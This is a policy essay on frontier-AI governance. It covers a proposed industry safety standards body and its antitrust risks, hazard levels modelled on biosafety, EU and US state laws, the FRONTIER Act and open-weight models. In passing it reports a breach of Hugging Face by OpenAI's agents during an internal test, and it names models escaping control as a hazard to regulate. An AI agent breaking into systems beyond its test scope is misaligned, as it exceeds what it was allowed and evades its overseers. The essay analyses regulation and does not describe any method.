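The fullest account of the plan is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report The Information published on 24 September. The founders intended to start the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) in late 2026 or early 2027. It would support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members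 thought CAISI had too few resources for testing, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

These powers would go well beyond a scale for jailbreaks. A company that helps accredit auditors has some influence over who inspects it. If it also helps set the benchmarks for a "frontier model", it has some influence over which of its competitors get inspected. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be covered at first, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

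Amazon and Microsoft aren't among the founders named in this account, though SAFA's membership was still undecided in September. If they stayed out, they would sell models assessed under rules that Google helped write. They would still have some leverage through their platforms, because an incident-reporting rule for a model on Bedrock or Foundry would be hard to apply without the cooperation of the company that runs the servers.

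The account also quotes a sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation. The Forum already has a similar purpose and shares three founders with SAFA. SAFA's backers would answer, correctly, that the Forum wasn't set up to test or audit anyone. It is harder to predict whether SAFA would test or audit anyone against the wishes of the companies that created it.

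### Can competitors agree on when to release a model?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has already accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) describes a fear that smaller rivals will be pushed out.

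The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. If Anthropic warns Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, customers lose nothing. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and the same reasoning should mostly apply to jailbreak reports because they are similar. A shared severity scale is also fairly safe if each developer decides for itself how to respond to a rating.

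The risk is greater if the companies agree not to release any model until it meets a common condition, since customers might then wait longer and pay more. Courts normally weigh a standard's harms against its benefits. But an agreement among the market leaders to delay their products could look like an ordinary agreement to restrict supply, which courts treat much more severely.

A sincere concern for safety isn't a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they justified a joint delay by saying that racing each other was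 dangerous.

A standards body can also be liable for the actions of the people who apply its standards. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading manufacturer of a boiler safety device sat on the committee responsible for that part of the society's code. He helped to obtain a letter from the society implying that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable. A standards group could face the same sort of claim if Google's staff helped to rate a jailbreak of a start-up's model as critical and Google's salespeople then quoted the rating.

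Cloud providers add a further difficulty because they control much of developers' access to customers. Amazon can generally decide on its own not to sell a model that fails a safety test. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed not to sell it, a small developer could lose access to most large business customers at once and could plausibly complain that its competitors had organised a boycott.

Anthropic has proposed a limited government waiver that would let AI companies coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the three companies don't need a waiver to work together on safety. He is probably right about exchanging technical information and writing voluntary standards. Anthropic's caution makes more sense for an agreement on how fast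 to develop or release models, which its chief executive also called for in September.

The White House has reportedly encouraged the companies to coordinate. It had drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, 李 writes. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government became more involved. That message doesn't clear an agreement under antitrust law. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not protect an unlawful agreement.

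A formal promise from the Justice Department not to sue would protect the companies more, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or a competitor like Cohere, which could sue for triple damages. Only Congress could give the companies a dependable exemption, and it would have to decide whether that exemption covered the cloud providers' decisions about which models to sell.

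## What would a public and binding classification look like?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short proposal that circulated on 17 November, would have the federal government set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Developers now do this under their own policies, and federal review before release is voluntary. The proposal names no author and has no bill number, so it isn't clear who would turn it into law.

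### The hazard-level proposal

Under the plan, NIST would set the levels with the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether each model's safeguards match its risk while the company is still building it. The plan's precedents are federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Examiners would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

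The plan is vaguest about how the levels would bind anyone. It doesn't specify how many levels there would be, which test results would put a model at each one, or whether an examiner who found weak safeguards could stop a release. It describes penalties in any detail only in a part about AI for military and intelligence missions, where a company that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability. A company that sold a consumer model with safeguards below the required level would be breaking the rules, but the plan specifies no penalty for that.

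Required safeguards would still fill a gap. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That claim is too broad if it includes Europe, where the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but it describes the US fairly well. A US state can require a company to publish a safety policy, but the company can comply by publishing a weak one.

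### How biosafety levels work

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe in a joint manual. Each level combines working practices, equipment and building design. At level 1, staff can handle harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench. Level 2 is for organisms such as *Staphylococcus aureus* and adds restricted access and safety cabinets for work that might create a spray. Level 3 is for organisms such as the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, which spreads through the air, so the building draws air from the corridors into the laboratory. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

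The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC advised level 2 for routine tests on patients' samples and level 3 for growing the virus. An AI scale could likewise give the same model one level when it answers questions and a higher one when it runs as an agent with access to a company's network.

The Energy Department assigns each nuclear facility a hazard category based largely on how much radioactive material it holds and how far the harm from an accident could reach. Category 1 is the most dangerous, whereas in biosafety the most dangerous level is 4.

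Both systems depend on knowledge that AI developers don't yet have. Microbiologists know how tuberculosis spreads, so they can work out which precautions will stop it. But nobody can yet calculate how strong a classifier must be to contain a model with a given level of hacking skill. A model is also a less stable hazard than a virus in a freezer, because it may become more dangerous when a user connects it to better tools.

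Biosafety levels are also designed to keep organisms inside a laboratory. This makes them a reasonable guide to protecting a model's weights, but a poor one for deciding what the model may tell customers, since a level 4 laboratory doesn't offer its organisms to the public. The levels mainly protect honest workers and their neighbours from accidents. Separate federal rules address theft and misuse. They require laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms to register, and their staff to pass government background checks. An AI scale would have to cover accidents, deliberate theft and misuse, and models that try to escape on their own.

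The biosafety manual is only advisory, but separate rules and the conditions on federal research grants make much of it binding. Publishing AI hazard levels within six months would likewise be only a first step, and Congress would probably have to make them compulsory.

### What the law already classifies

The EU and several US states already have legal definitions of the models or developers that need special rules.

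| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and, for large developers, publish a safety policy | From 1 January 2026 |
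| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same two figures as California after amendments in 2026 | Publish a safety policy, report safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Annual audits by an independent third party | Passed by July 2026 |

New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties under the RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly report on Washington, says Illinois is the first state to require this kind of audit.

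None of these laws has a scale of hazard levels. Each either covers a model or developer or doesn't, though California places extra duties on large companies. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would presumably be classed as posing systemic risk in the EU but fall below California's threshold.

Under the EU's legal definition, a model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities". A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have them, but its developer can argue that it is less dangerous than its compute implies. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

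California may soon extend its rules. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom presented an 85-page plan that would widen disclosure to cover loss of control and make sure auditors assess risks accurately, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). He offered it as a template for federal law.

### Does a company that only hosts a model have duties?

The EU's systemic-risk duties fall on the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Anthropic therefore remains responsible for Claude when a customer uses it through Amazon Bedrock, and Amazon doesn't take on those duties just by hosting the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, another company can take on duties if it modifies a model heavily, usually with more than a third of the original training compute.

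California's law applies to whoever trained the model or started training it, and New York's takes the same approach. Amazon could have duties under these laws for its own Nova models, but selling Claude wouldn't by itself create any. Illinois's audits are also aimed at developers.

These state laws leave out companies that control important safeguards. A cloud provider may be the first to notice an intruder near the model weights, but the laws make the developer responsible for reporting incidents.

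Earlier and newer proposals would go further. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have made operators of large computing clusters check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require "inference providers", the services that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI would gain from such a rule because it depends on other companies' data centres, but it is sensible to give providers that responsibility.

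The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, might also reach cloud platforms. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A platform that earned that much by reselling one model could arguably be an operator.

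The bill followed the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but might not have applied to it. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The breach involved an unreleased model and began in an internal test. If the agencies responsible for a hazard scale tested it against real incidents, they would quickly find this gap.

### The FRONTIER Act

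The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with other members on 23 July 2026. It would give developers different duties depending on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. California uses the same figures. OpenAI's policy sets a far higher threshold for severe harm, so a risk could meet the legal definition of catastrophic without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe.

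A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to verify developers' safety work. Each very large developer would have to hire one to judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the office's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This is closer to a test of adequacy than ARI's complaint suggests, although someone would still have to decide what is acceptable. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

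The verifiers would depend on fees from the companies they judge, unlike the federal examiners in the November proposal. The bill addresses this by having GAO report every year on whether the auditors remain independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary. The commentary also describes a public registry of large developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no actual harm, so officials could learn about near misses.

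The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials would then have a published standard for an emergency, which they lacked in June. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon finding were right, the finding probably would not have met this standard, because a bypass that gives users nothing beyond what weaker models already provide can hardly create an imminent catastrophe.

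The bill had not become law by the start of December. In September it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Since then its two main authors have come to disagree over state law. The July version would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, and she might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

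Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by early January. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would usually need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory, risk-based rules, but describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain.

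Another bill would make the government's review itself compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The June executive order does not specify what follows a bad result or a missed deadline, whereas the bill covers both.

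### Compute, company size or tested capability?

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the rules will apply, and it can't lower the figure by doing badly on a test. But compute is only a proxy for danger. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can learn a great deal with little compute, and any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That number would have been hard to correct because any new definition would have needed a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. California instead requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting by 2027.

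Company size is a practical criterion because audits and safety teams cost money, and a revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups that couldn't pay for them. Revenue is also easy to check. But a company can raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model before it sells anything. The commentary on the FRONTIER Act mentions the laboratory SSI, which was worth $32 billion when its author last heard. A test based on last year's revenue could miss a company like that just as its first model became dangerous.

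Tested capability, the trigger in the June executive order, is the only one of the three triggers that measures the danger itself. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the rules might take effect only after the weights are already worth stealing. Developers who run their own tests also have a reason not to test too thoroughly.

Combining the triggers works better than choosing one. Compute could decide which developers must submit to testing, and the test results could decide which safeguards they need. Regulators would also need the power to apply the rules to a model below the compute threshold, as the Commission can. Revenue is better suited to lighter duties, such as how often a company must pay for an audit, because it is unrelated to whether a model can hack into a bank.

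The tests could stay secret even if the criteria that trigger a review were public. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export-control rules have long included public technical limits, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. With a similar public limit, AI developers would know whether they were likely to face review.

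### Why open-weight models are hard to fit

A hazard scale works best if regulators can change a model's level when they learn more. Suppose they put a hosted model at level 2, and six months later somebody builds a tool that lets it break into hospital networks. The regulators can move the model to level 3, and the developer can add classifiers or restrict access the same day. If the model's weights are public, the new level doesn't affect the copies people already have.

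Safeguards can make a hosted model with a high hazard level safe enough to sell, but anyone who downloads open weights or steals a hosted model's weights can avoid many of them. Regulators would therefore have to grade the model without its safeguards, after testers had tried to make it more dangerous, and allow a margin for tools that don't exist yet.

A wide margin would keep useful models off the market. A hospital might want to run an open-weight model on its own machines so that patients' records never leave the building. Defenders can also study such a model more closely than a hosted one. But a narrow margin risks a mistake that nobody can correct. A developer could reduce that risk by offering the model only as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, although this wouldn't reveal dangers that appear after that period.

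Existing triggers cover open-weight developers unevenly. The EU exempts open-source models from some of its documentation rules, but not those with systemic risk. A revenue threshold may miss open-weight developers, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. Developers in other countries may ignore American rules. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, another 2026 bill, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. That would protect those devices but wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the same models.

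Cloud providers could enforce some of the rules after release. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware that many users rent, so a law could require platforms to stop offering a model once its level rose. This would resemble DNA screening more than biosafety levels. Anyone can read the published genetic sequence of smallpox, but many companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. Screening by cloud providers would be weaker, because a user could run an unlabelled copy of the model on rented machines and a well-funded group could buy its own hardware.

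Incident reporting can help even when a recall is impossible. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a compulsory system for dealing with incidents after deployment, and compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biological research. After a crash, an aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type, but if attackers were using an open-weight model, officials could only warn likely victims, help them fix the flaws and ask platforms to stop serving the model.
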